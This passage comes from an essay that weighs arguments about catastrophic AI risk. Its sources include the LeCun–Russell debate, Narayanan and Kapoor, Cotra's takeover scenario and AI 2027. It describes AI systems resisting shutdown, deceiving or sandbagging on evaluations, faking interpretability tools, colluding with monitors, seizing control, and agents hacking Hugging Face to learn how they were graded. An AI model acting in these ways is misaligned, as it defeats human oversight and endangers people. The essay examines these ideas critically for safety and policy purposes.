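Pinker's stronger point is that engineers develop technology in small steps, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety. He reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, and he credits governments and engineers who learned from accident statistics. This is good evidence that societies produce safeguards. However, these safeguards came after a great many people had died. Societies cannot learn this way from an accident that leaves no survivors, which is the kind Bostrom had in mind.

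### Cars without brakes

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, made a similar objection in 2019. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written an article arguing that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the exchange.

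Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan then includes pressing the button. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off before it delivers. The robot scores 0.99 on average if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. It needs no hatred, ambition or survival instinct to choose the button. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on and to gain power.

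LeCun said that he understood this, but that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people could build super-intelligent machines but gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He thought someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out "some safeguard terms in the objective", meaning parts of the goal that rule out or penalise bad behaviour. He compared Russell's argument to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He added that if the safeguard terms failed, people could add new ones, attack the machine physically, or build a second machine solely to neutralise it.

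LeCun is right that one extra term changes the result in the toy example. Suppose the designers subtract 5 points for harming the human. Suppose also that the robot can put an impenetrable barrier around its off switch, an option Zador raised in the discussion.

| What the robot does (all figures invented) | Score with no safeguard term | Score with a penalty of 5 for harming the human |
|---|---|---|
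| Leaves the human and the switch alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switches off the human | 1 | −4 |
| Puts a barrier around its off switch | 1 | 1 |

The penalty protects the human, so the robot's best option is now the barrier. Zador had offered the barrier as an alternative to killing people. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The designers could penalise barriers too, but Richard Mallah, another participant, pointed out that there are too many such caveats to add each one explicitly.

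LeCun's better answer was that nobody has to think of them all in advance. People correct laws when they find loopholes, and correcting machines would be easier because people can modify their objectives directly. By the end, he thought that he and Russell might disagree only about the risk of accidentally building very powerful systems whose bad objectives were "(somehow)" impossible to modify. The coffee robot suggests how that could happen. A machine with a reason to stop people from switching it off also has a reason, by Bostrom's argument, to stop them from editing its goal.

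Zador's main objection was that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan, because attacking them would risk retaliation. Russell answered that his claim was only about the model he had defined. The claim holds for that model, but how closely the model resembles real machines remains an open question. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, later complained that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a system learns to seek it.

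Russell's most persuasive evidence came from LeCun's own employer, Facebook. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point. He argued that Facebook's platform was not especially smart, but it was powerful because it reached billions of people, and competent engineers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because the company had seen the side effects and corrected them. Both were right about Facebook, which did add safeguards, but only after the system had been running for some time.

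Russell also wanted safeguards. He proposed that machines should not be given a fixed objective and should be left uncertain about what people value, so that they would avoid interfering with things whose value was unclear. He did not believe that anyone could work out the right objective beforehand and install it.

Bengio, who tried to summarise both sides, suggested that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador but would not satisfy Russell. If failure killed all eight billion people, a 0.1% chance of it would mean eight million expected deaths. Bengio also worried that a single person might release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. LeCun had asked why "we" would leave out the brakes, but one such person could leave them out even if nearly everyone else was careful.

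### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since given the fullest version of this reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change a great deal, as electricity and the internet did. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that existential threats were a valid worry. But he saw many bottlenecks between AI's growing capability and its effects, and he expected those effects to take decades.

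Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They disagree with Bostrom about whether capability leads to power. In their view, a system becomes dangerous mainly when people give it control over important things, and organisations have good reasons not to give it that control.

One reason is that a system has to do well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make consequential decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a survey of about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as assessing risk in criminal sentencing and predicting child maltreatment. Most still used decades-old methods, largely because complex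 models are harder to test.

Businesses also have a selfish motive to control AI well, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Where that motive is too weak, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to strengthen it. American meatpackers, mining companies, steamboat operators and clothing manufacturers once competed by cutting safety. Customers and workers could not easily judge how safe companies were, and companies did not bear the full cost of the harm they caused. Inspections, liability and labelling changed that and ended the competition to cut safety.

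The argument is that incentives will produce safeguards once the law has corrected the incentives, so anyone who quotes it to show that AI needs no regulation has misread it.

### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern evidence is a comparison of four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously, reportedly has a strong safety culture, and leads the field in safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results. It lost its licence, fell behind Waymo, and was about to shut down by the time of the essay. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as test drivers, faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, but Narayanan and Kapoor said it remained to be seen how much this would harm the company.

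They believe that safety contributed to commercial success here, which is convincing in Cruise's case. But four companies are a small sample, and the outcome for one is undecided. A regulator also had to revoke Cruise's licence, so the case shows what a market can do when somebody can remove a company from it. At least two of the companies still took the risks, although they could have foreseen the penalty.

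Narayanan and Kapoor offer a counterexample of their own. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and have arguably paid too little attention to its safety. TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. They attribute the difference from cars partly to history, since transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of motoring, people did not think manufacturers were responsible for safety.

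The more important difference is how easily harm can be traced to its cause. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about which social harms the recommendation systems have caused. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to gather evidence early. That is sensible, but their expectation weakens the general claim that companies will build in safeguards, because companies will do so more reliably where people can see the harm and trace it to the product.

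### When passing the test proves little

The argument that systems must earn important roles depends on how well performance in a minor role predicts performance in an important one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe two systems whose tests differed from the real job. A hospital tool made by the software company Epic to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, information not available when the prediction was needed. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had apparently not expected any.

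The problem is worse if a system can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 systems would cause serious harm if they had enough power, and that a test catches 90 of them and passes all the safe systems. Of the 910 systems that pass, 10 are harmful, so a system that passes has about a 1% chance of being harmful, down from 10% before the test. If instead all the harmful systems recognise the test and behave well until it is over, all 1,000 pass and the risk is still 10%. More tests do not help if the systems recognise every one, because the tests then all fail for the same reason, as safety valves can in a common-cause failure.

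Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, which researchers call deceptive alignment. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard deception as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for it, and they can examine a model's internal workings, which they could not do with a human deceiver. They can also use other AI systems to help. If they still miss some deception, safeguards outside the model remain.

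That may turn out to be right, but it changes the argument. Catching the shoplifting robot took no special research, because anyone could see what it had done. Detecting a system that hides its behaviour requires methods that work, and developing them can take longer than a company is willing to wait. Ordinary testing could even make detection harder, because it removes the systems with obvious faults and leaves those with subtle ones.

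Bengio had raised a related difficulty a year earlier in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). Engineers design how a modern AI system learns but do not directly design its behaviour. What it learns is so complex and opaque that they struggle to rule out hidden intentions.

He also described a failure that requires no deception. Suppose people give a system a goal, along with safety instructions written in ordinary language. If the goal is hard to achieve within those instructions, the system will search for a solution and may find one that satisfies their wording but defeats their purpose, much as clever lawyers do with tax law. A system on probation tends to get easier jobs, where the goal and the instructions rarely conflict, so it could pass every test honestly and find the loophole only after it is promoted to harder ones.

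### Who pays for a failure

The business motive for safety is limited because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend $200 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent expected damage of fifty times its cost.

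Bengio makes this argument with historical cases. Fossil fuel companies profited while others bore the cost of climate change, and drug companies sold thalidomide, which had severe side effects. He says developers need not be callous for this to happen, because when future risks are so uncertain, they can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time. Russell had already used the example of fossil fuel companies in 2019, when LeCun claimed that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be "explicitly designed as such", since nobody had designed those companies to endanger humanity.

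Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company might be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy is "little consolation", because it might take civilisation down with it. They see this as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power in the first place. They are less worried about races between countries, since they expect most accidents to harm the country that allowed them. They compare AI with nuclear power, where local accidents produced a strong public backlash and no international race to cut safety. (They leave military AI out of their analysis, so the argument does not cover what may be the most competitive use of all.)

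The early history of nuclear power only partly supports the comparison. Fear of liability was holding American companies back from building reactors until Congress, which wanted the reactors built, capped that liability in the Price-Anderson Act. A government that wanted to lead in AI could weaken the same incentive.

Companies also escape the consequences if nobody can trace the harm to them. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, explained in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (2026) that to shut down a rogue AI agent, someone would have to trace the harm to the agent, find its hardware and whoever was responsible for it, and have the power to turn that hardware off. The agent might be running in another country or on many machines. LeCun and Pinker both assumed that people could physically defeat a badly behaved machine,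 which is much easier when it is in one place.

### Speculative risks and defences elsewhere

If incentives do not guarantee safe models, governments have to decide what to do about the possibility of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor divide risks by the kind of uncertainty involved. They call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk, because an estimate that it has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee, and more observation will not remove much of the uncertainty. Catastrophic misalignment is currently a speculative risk by this definition.

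A speculative risk is therefore not necessarily a small one. Astronomers had good reason to keep watching the asteroid 2024 YR4 while its estimated chance of hitting Earth was 2%, and they could measure its path from a safe distance, years before any impact. It is less clear what observation could show that an extremely capable AI system was safe to trust with power before anyone had given it that power.

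Like Sunstein, Narayanan and Kapoor see no sound basis for putting a probability on AI catastrophe, but they do not adopt maximin. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty through research and reporting requirements, and to prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This approach, which they call resilience, includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and, above all, downstream defences.

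They illustrate these defences with phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Making it refuse all such requests would harm legitimate users, whereas email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whoever wrote the message. They would deal with biological weapons in the same way, by controlling access to dangerous materials and screening purchases. The same defences would also offer some protection against a misaligned system.

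This is the best part of their case because it does not depend on the model being safe, and it even allows for a reckless developer or a stolen model. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument about incentives, because the incentives to build defences that benefit everyone are weak. Narayanan and Kapoor note the long-standing complaint that governments, too, spend far too little on preventing pandemics.

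How well such defences work also depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses and repair them first. Bengio thinks biology could favour the attacker, who could develop a pathogen in secret and release it while the defenders were still looking for a cure. Secrecy is also a problem for LeCun's specialised police machine, which could not stop an attack it didn't know about.

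Some resilience policies also conflict with precautions against Bostrom's scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because many products would then share one model's weaknesses. They cautiously favour competition and open-weight models. They admit that both would make a superintelligence harder to control, if one were possible, and recommend that governments be ready to change policy.

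### What Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026

In May 2026 the pair published the essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* In *At a glance*, a list of their writings, they describe it with the words "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance". A harder case for them came in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

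The 2025 essay had said that risks come mainly from deploying AI and less from developing it. Here the harm happened during a test, before the system had been approved for any role. This complicates the argument that dangerous systems will fail their early tests, because the test revealed a problem with the agents but did not contain it.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor write that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions and that known methods of control would have prevented the hack. LeCun had asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. By their account, one of the world's leading AI companies left out safeguards that were already available. This weakens the assumption that competent people will use the safeguards they know about. It does not make the paperclip maximiser scenario as a whole more likely,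 because the agents were neither all-powerful nor beyond anyone's control.

Narayanan and Kapoor still reject the idea that better alignment of models would be enough, and are cautiously optimistic that control methods can keep up with more capable agents. They say this depends on investment in research, in turning known techniques into usable tools, and in changing companies so that they adopt them. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and to see standards for how the companies govern themselves, to end what they call a "move fast and break things" attitude. Bengio used the same phrase two years earlier to explain why companies could not be relied on to build only safe AI.

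## Two written takeover scenarios: Cotra's of 2022 and AI 2027

In two widely read takeover scenarios, Cotra's of 2022 and AI 2027, companies train their models to behave and test them carefully, but people lose control anyway. These scenarios differ from the case LeCun questioned, in which someone builds a powerful machine without brakes. To judge them, a reader has to find where each safeguard fails and check whether the scenario gives reasons for that failure or simply assumes it.

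### Cotra's three assumptions

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Magma uses methods that were already common in 2022, on a much larger scale. Alex learns to predict text and images, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Finally, it practises on a huge range of tasks, from chess to programming to business advice. People or automatic systems reward it for good results, and training adjusts it to earn more reward.

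Cotra thinks that AI systems are more likely than not to take over if three assumptions hold. The first is that AI companies race forward and do not pause before their models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that the training method keeps working as models grow, until it produces one that can do advanced research on its own. The third is that companies make only a "naive safety effort", working hard on their models' everyday behaviour but taking only the most obvious steps against a takeover.

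Cotra considered the assumption about training plausible enough to deserve attention. She adopted the other two without claiming to believe them, to see what would happen if nobody went beyond basic safeguards, and therefore what better ones would have to achieve. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky planned to relax those two assumptions in later posts. Of the four uses of a scenario, hers is closest to a stress test.

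Magma makes a naive but real effort at safety. It rewards Alex for honesty, looks for cases where Alex deceives people, trains it on similar cases, and then checks on fresh examples whether the deception has gone. Cotra expects this to succeed, in the sense that Magma's researchers eventually cannot devise a test that Alex fails. Alex stops making prejudiced remarks, no longer deletes customers' code by mistake, and is good enough to sell.

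Magma does not try methods that were still experimental in 2022, such as those meant to give a model feedback on its internal computation as well as its behaviour, or to help human supervisors keep up with a model that knows more than they do. Cotra left these out because nobody had yet used them successfully to train a leading model.

### From good behaviour to takeover

A model that can automate AI research will know that it is in training and have a good idea of what its evaluators like. Sometimes the evaluators are wrong. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by lying about how the solar system works. She uses the phrase "playing the training game" for the strategy of doing whatever looks best to the people scoring the model, even when the model knows they intended something else.

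Better supervision may not remove the incentive, as an invented example shows. Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks worth one point each, and evaluators mistakenly prefer a false answer on 10 of them. An honest model scores 990, and a model that plays the game scores 1,000. Magma then hires more thoughtful evaluators, who correct nine of the mistakes. The honest model now scores 999, but training still favours the other model, which scores 1,000. If Magma corrects the last mistake too, the models tie, so the score still doesn't favour the honest one.

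Cotra considers six simple safeguards of this kind, including asking Alex to explain its choices and setting traps that give it a chance to misbehave. She thinks each would improve Alex's everyday behaviour but leave it with a reason to play the training game. Traps, for instance, would reward Alex for working out whether a situation is a trap.

A critic could accept all three assumptions and still disagree here. A difference of one point in 1,000 might be too small to affect training, or honesty might be much easier to learn than strategic deception. Cotra considers such arguments and finds them unconvincing. She says it would be risky to rely on training that is powerful enough to produce Alex but happens to favour honesty even when honesty scores lower. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the deceptive strategy would win.

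While Alex stays in the laboratory, its manipulation does limited damage, like employees flattering their bosses. Cotra also assumes that Magma can easily switch it off at this stage, though she thinks the real situation would be more dangerous. Magma then releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, which design computer chips, earn money and improve AI. This work leads to more and better copies. People can no longer follow it, so they reward crude results such as rising profits. Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022.

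Eventually the copies could get more reward by taking control of the reward system than by doing what people want. If they have developed other goals, Cotra expects that escaping human control would help them achieve those too. The copies might happen to want to help people, but many other goals would have produced the same scores in training.

Magma may catch an early attempt. Under the naive-effort assumption, it penalises the behaviour and carries on. But people can punish only the attempts that fail, so Alex learns to wait for one that will succeed. Magma could shut Alex down permanently, but a competitor might then release a similar model.

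Cotra's scenario assumes that there is no decision to stop and no training method beyond the basics. It includes testing, supervision and punishment, but she argues that these safeguards fail.

### What Cotra did not predict

Cotra wrote that the exact scenario was very unlikely to happen. She expected slower progress, more specialised models and no clear line between laboratory and release. She thought that avoiding a takeover would probably take more than the basic measures, but she was not confident of this and did not claim that avoiding one would be extremely difficult.

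However, she also argued that the racing assumption might be accurate. If people can build enormously powerful AI, she expected someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to try, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. The least cautious developers would then set the pace, which could make the naive-effort assumption effectively true as well. So near the end of the essay, she openly half expects both assumptions to hold, though she had adopted them for the sake of argument. This makes the essay easy to misquote, either as a forecast or as a pure hypothetical.

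Cotra also warned that evidence might not settle the matter, because a model that has learned to pass the tests looks the same as an honest one. This also weakens her argument, since a theory that fits both good and bad behaviour is hard to refute. Still, she sensibly suggested that companies agree in advance on which observations should worry them.

### How OpenBrain's safeguards fail

Unlike Cotra's scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is meant as a forecast. Its introduction gives the goal as "predictive accuracy" but presents the story as one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo, the lead author, who had previously worked at OpenAI, and his colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, starting over many times until they found the result plausible. Because the failures of safeguards are part of a forecast, it is fair to ask for evidence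 for each of them.

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company competing with a Chinese one called DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of models, starting with Agent-1, each of which helps build the next. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which together make about a year's worth of ordinary progress in AI methods every week.

OpenBrain has many more safeguards than Magma:

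| Safeguard | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Training models to follow a written specification that includes honesty | Outside a narrow range of tasks, training cannot tell honest claims from claims that merely look honest |
| Security for the models' parameters | It improves, but not enough to stop a determined state, and China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 |
| An agreement to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment | "Deployment" covers only release outside the company, so the institute never sees the models OpenBrain keeps for itself |
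| Human checking | People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one |
| Older models that monitor newer ones | Agent-3 cannot understand the internal "language" in which Agent-4 thinks, and Agent-4 knows how to look good to it |
| Defences against hackers | OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of them |

The failure of the agreement with the British institute is the most believable of these failures. It happens because a definition written for one situation doesn't cover the next, which requires no assumption about how AI systems think.

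AI 2027 does include one safeguard that works. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller model that reliably refuses dangerous requests. When an outside tester retrains a copy on public data about biological weapons, it becomes alarmingly good at helping amateurs make them. The model is fairly safe as long as it runs on OpenBrain's servers, but the government fears that terrorists who stole it could destroy civilisation.

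The safeguards also catch Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to some copies of it, those copies do better alignment work, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing it badly on purpose. Tools for examining the model's internal workings show it thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming, so their scenario assumes better luck on this point than they thought humanity could count on.

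By then OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for its research, its network security and the design of the next model. If Agent-4 is untrustworthy, all three are in doubt at once, which is a common-cause failure.

### The vote

OpenBrain's safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4. Somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, Congress demands answers, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

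In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain edits the specification and does a little retraining, and the warning signs disappear, much as they do after Magma's penalties. Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 then gives the committee reassuring evidence, including a fake mind-reading tool that produces accurate results in every test but shows Agent-5's thoughts as harmless. Agent-5 gains the trust of the government and the armed forces. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which builds factories and robots worldwide. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way, kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

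In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot much without someone noticing. It speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect America's lead, the President transfers most of five rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

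At the moment of the vote, Agent-4 is the same in both endings. In one, two committee members change their minds, and safeguards that OpenBrain could have used earlier turn out to work. *AI 2027* therefore portrays control of advanced AI as technically possible. Its decision-makers have good reason to stop, but a rival is close behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor had to address this same weakness in the argument from incentives.

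Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarise the two outcomes of AI 2027 as human extinction and, in the slowdown ending, an irreversible concentration of power. The measures that keep the AI under control in that ending also leave a small group of people in control of it, and the scenario includes much less to guard against those people than against the AI.

Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. Its introduction says it is not a recommendation, but its 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's call for AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. In *AI 2027*, outsiders learn about Agent-4's misalignment only because of a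 leak.

### What the pace can and cannot test

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the measures it could quantify had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In the scenario, the committee votes in October 2027, 30 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, the same events would take about 46 months and the vote would fall in early 2029.

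This is useful evidence about timing, and the group deserves credit for publishing it. But it does not test the claims about safeguards, because companies could control AI well or badly whether it advances on schedule or at half that speed. A slower pace does help indirectly, by giving researchers and governments more time.

Other observations, which benchmark scores can't provide, would be more relevant. One is whether companies let a model guard the network it runs on. Another is whether they show outside evaluators the models they use only internally. A third is whether, when a test result is worrying, they look for the cause or retrain the model until the result improves.

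### Defences that stand still

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that in the scenario, the leading AI's ability to attack grows enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

In AI 2027's race ending, the world has cures for most diseases by the end of 2029. A few months later, a dozen engineered pathogens infect almost everyone without anybody noticing. This is a problem for the scenario because a society with such advanced medicine could presumably also afford defences such as monitoring the air for new viruses and filtering it in large buildings.

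The scenario provides a partial reply to Buterin's objection. By 2030 Consensus-1 runs the economy and has governments under its influence, so it would probably also run the virus detectors. If the defenders all rely on the attacker's system, their defences can fail together, however advanced they are. The objection is therefore strongest for the years before 2028, when companies, hospitals and other governments could still strengthen their defences using AI systems that OpenBrain did not control.

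Whether that would be enough depends largely on speed. In the scenario, the closest rival is about three months behind the leader in November 2027. If the leader is advancing at 50 times the normal rate, that lag equals more than 12 years of ordinary progress, and the second-best AI might be little help against the best. At twice the normal rate, it equals six months. Installing air filters takes time however intelligent the AI is, but so does building the factories and robots that Consensus-1 needs.

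### Would there be warning signs?

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak compares *AI 2027* with the story of "Sable" in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Sable is an AI that escapes from its developer by copying itself, then releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to physical resources. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, finds *AI 2027* much more realistic. *AI 2027* relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a series of improving models inside plausible institutions.

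Barak still thinks that what researchers have learned in recent years makes such a scenario less likely, and that people on a path toward it should see warning signs. Today's models lie, cut corners and disobey instructions, but their failures usually relate to the task. A model told to fix a program might cheat on the test that checks it, but as far as Barak can tell, it does not pretend to fix the program while pursuing an unrelated plan of its own. He calls this "bounded misalignment".

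If he is right, AI systems can monitor each other, and extra monitors catch more of the bad actions. But if the monitors secretly collude with the model they watch, even a hundred may catch nothing. *AI 2027* assumes that Agent-4 colludes with its successor, so monitoring is useless in that scenario. Under bounded misalignment, the monitor could even be a stronger model than the one it watches.

Barak does not claim to have proved this, and he admits that scheming could emerge in more capable models and that testing for it will get harder. He therefore wants developers to look for it throughout training, because a model that has just begun to scheme may still be bad at hiding it. He also doubts that misalignment will stay constant as models help to build their successors. A 10% increase with each generation would make it almost seven times as bad after 20 generations, while a 10% decrease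 would leave about an eighth of it. Barak is optimistic that developers can achieve the decrease, but says this remains to be seen.

The Hugging Face hack partly fits his description, in that the agents' misbehaviour concerned their task. But hundreds of agents took part, so AI systems may not need a secret long-term goal to act together against the rules. This possibility matters to anyone who relies on them to monitor one another.

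Warning signs would not be enough by themselves either. Cotra expected people to disagree about what the signs meant. In *AI 2027*, the safety team explains the signs and a newspaper publishes them, but six of the ten decision-makers vote to continue.

### When an "if" turns into a fact

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised speculative arguments of this general form about nanotechnology in *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007). Such arguments begin with an "if", a technology that might one day be possible, and continue with a "then", a consequence that seems to demand attention now. He complained that people end up treating the possibility as a fact, which distracts them from existing problems.

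Cotra's essay shows how much a reader can overstate the risk by ignoring a scenario's conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that companies race, a 40% chance that her training method keeps working, and a 50% chance that the safety effort is naive. If these are independent, all three hold 10% of the time. If a takeover follows in 60% of those cases, the risk by this route is 6%. Cotra suspects that racing makes a naive effort more likely. If racing raises the chance of a naive effort to 90%, the risk is about 11%. Both figures are alarming, but they are far below 60%, which is the chance of a takeover only if all three conditions hold.

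*AI 2027* seems more exposed to this objection because it has more steps. If ten steps are each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. But many of the steps are replaceable. If China failed to steal Agent-2, for example, the race would probably continue. Only the steps with no substitute should reduce the probability of the ending much, and the most important of these is that people keep relying on an AI they have good reason to distrust.

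Nordmann's complaint also applies better to the assumption that a training method will keep working than to the assumption that companies will make only a naive safety effort. Whether the method keeps working is a question of fact, and people can waste a lot of effort preparing for a technology that never arrives. But companies partly control how they approach safety, so a warning about what will happen if their effort is naive can be worth making because they can still choose otherwise.

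### Working backwards from extinction

Cotra and Kokotajlo began with a company and followed events forward. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the American research institute RAND instead worked backward from extinction to its possible causes. They tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate.

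They found that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, but they could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to have that goal, control machinery in the physical world, keep running without human help, and deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has robots and factories before it attacks and uses drones to hunt the survivors, so the scenario meets most of these requirements.

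RAND's approach is useful because each requirement suggests something to watch for or prevent. Governments could, for example, limit how much machinery an AI system controls. But failing to rule something out is a weak result, because it leaves the probability open. The study also covered only extinction, so an AI system that took power and kept people alive would not count, and neither would the small group of human rulers in the slowdown ending.

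*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, preprint, October 2026) also covers those outcomes. It distinguishes extinction from permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human control. For scenarios in which AI acts on its own, it lists weak safeguards as a separate condition, alongside the system's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world, so a writer who follows this scheme has to say so when a scenario leaves safeguards out.

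Sienicki and Sienicki express the general idea as a gap, the capability of AI minus society's capacity to control it. Suppose capability rises from 10 to 20 while control rises from 15 to 22. The gap grows from −5 to −2, but control still exceeds capability. A growing gap therefore does not prove that control is inadequate, they argue, and a constant one may already be dangerous. They also concede that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so the formula is useful for framing the question but cannot be used to calculate an answer.

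Sienicki and Sienicki more usefully demand separate evidence for each step: that something goes wrong and spreads, that people fail to stop it, and that they then fail to recover. Experiments in which models deceive their evaluators support the first step of *AI 2027*, but they are not evidence that a committee would ignore the results or that drones could find every survivor. The Sienicki framework gives no probabilities and is only as informative as the evidence that others put into it.

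AI 2027 describes a quieter way to lose control permanently, in which people hand over important decisions, gradually lose real influence, and finally lose any realistic way to get it back. In the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues name December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could have kept control of their future. The economy is booming at that point, and the pathogen attack is two and a half years away.

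## Laws that judge a model with its safeguards removed

Anyone drafting an AI law has to decide whether to judge a model as its developer sells it, with refusals and filters in place, or by what it could do without them. Between 2023 and 2025, drafters in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels made different choices.

### The American order of 2023

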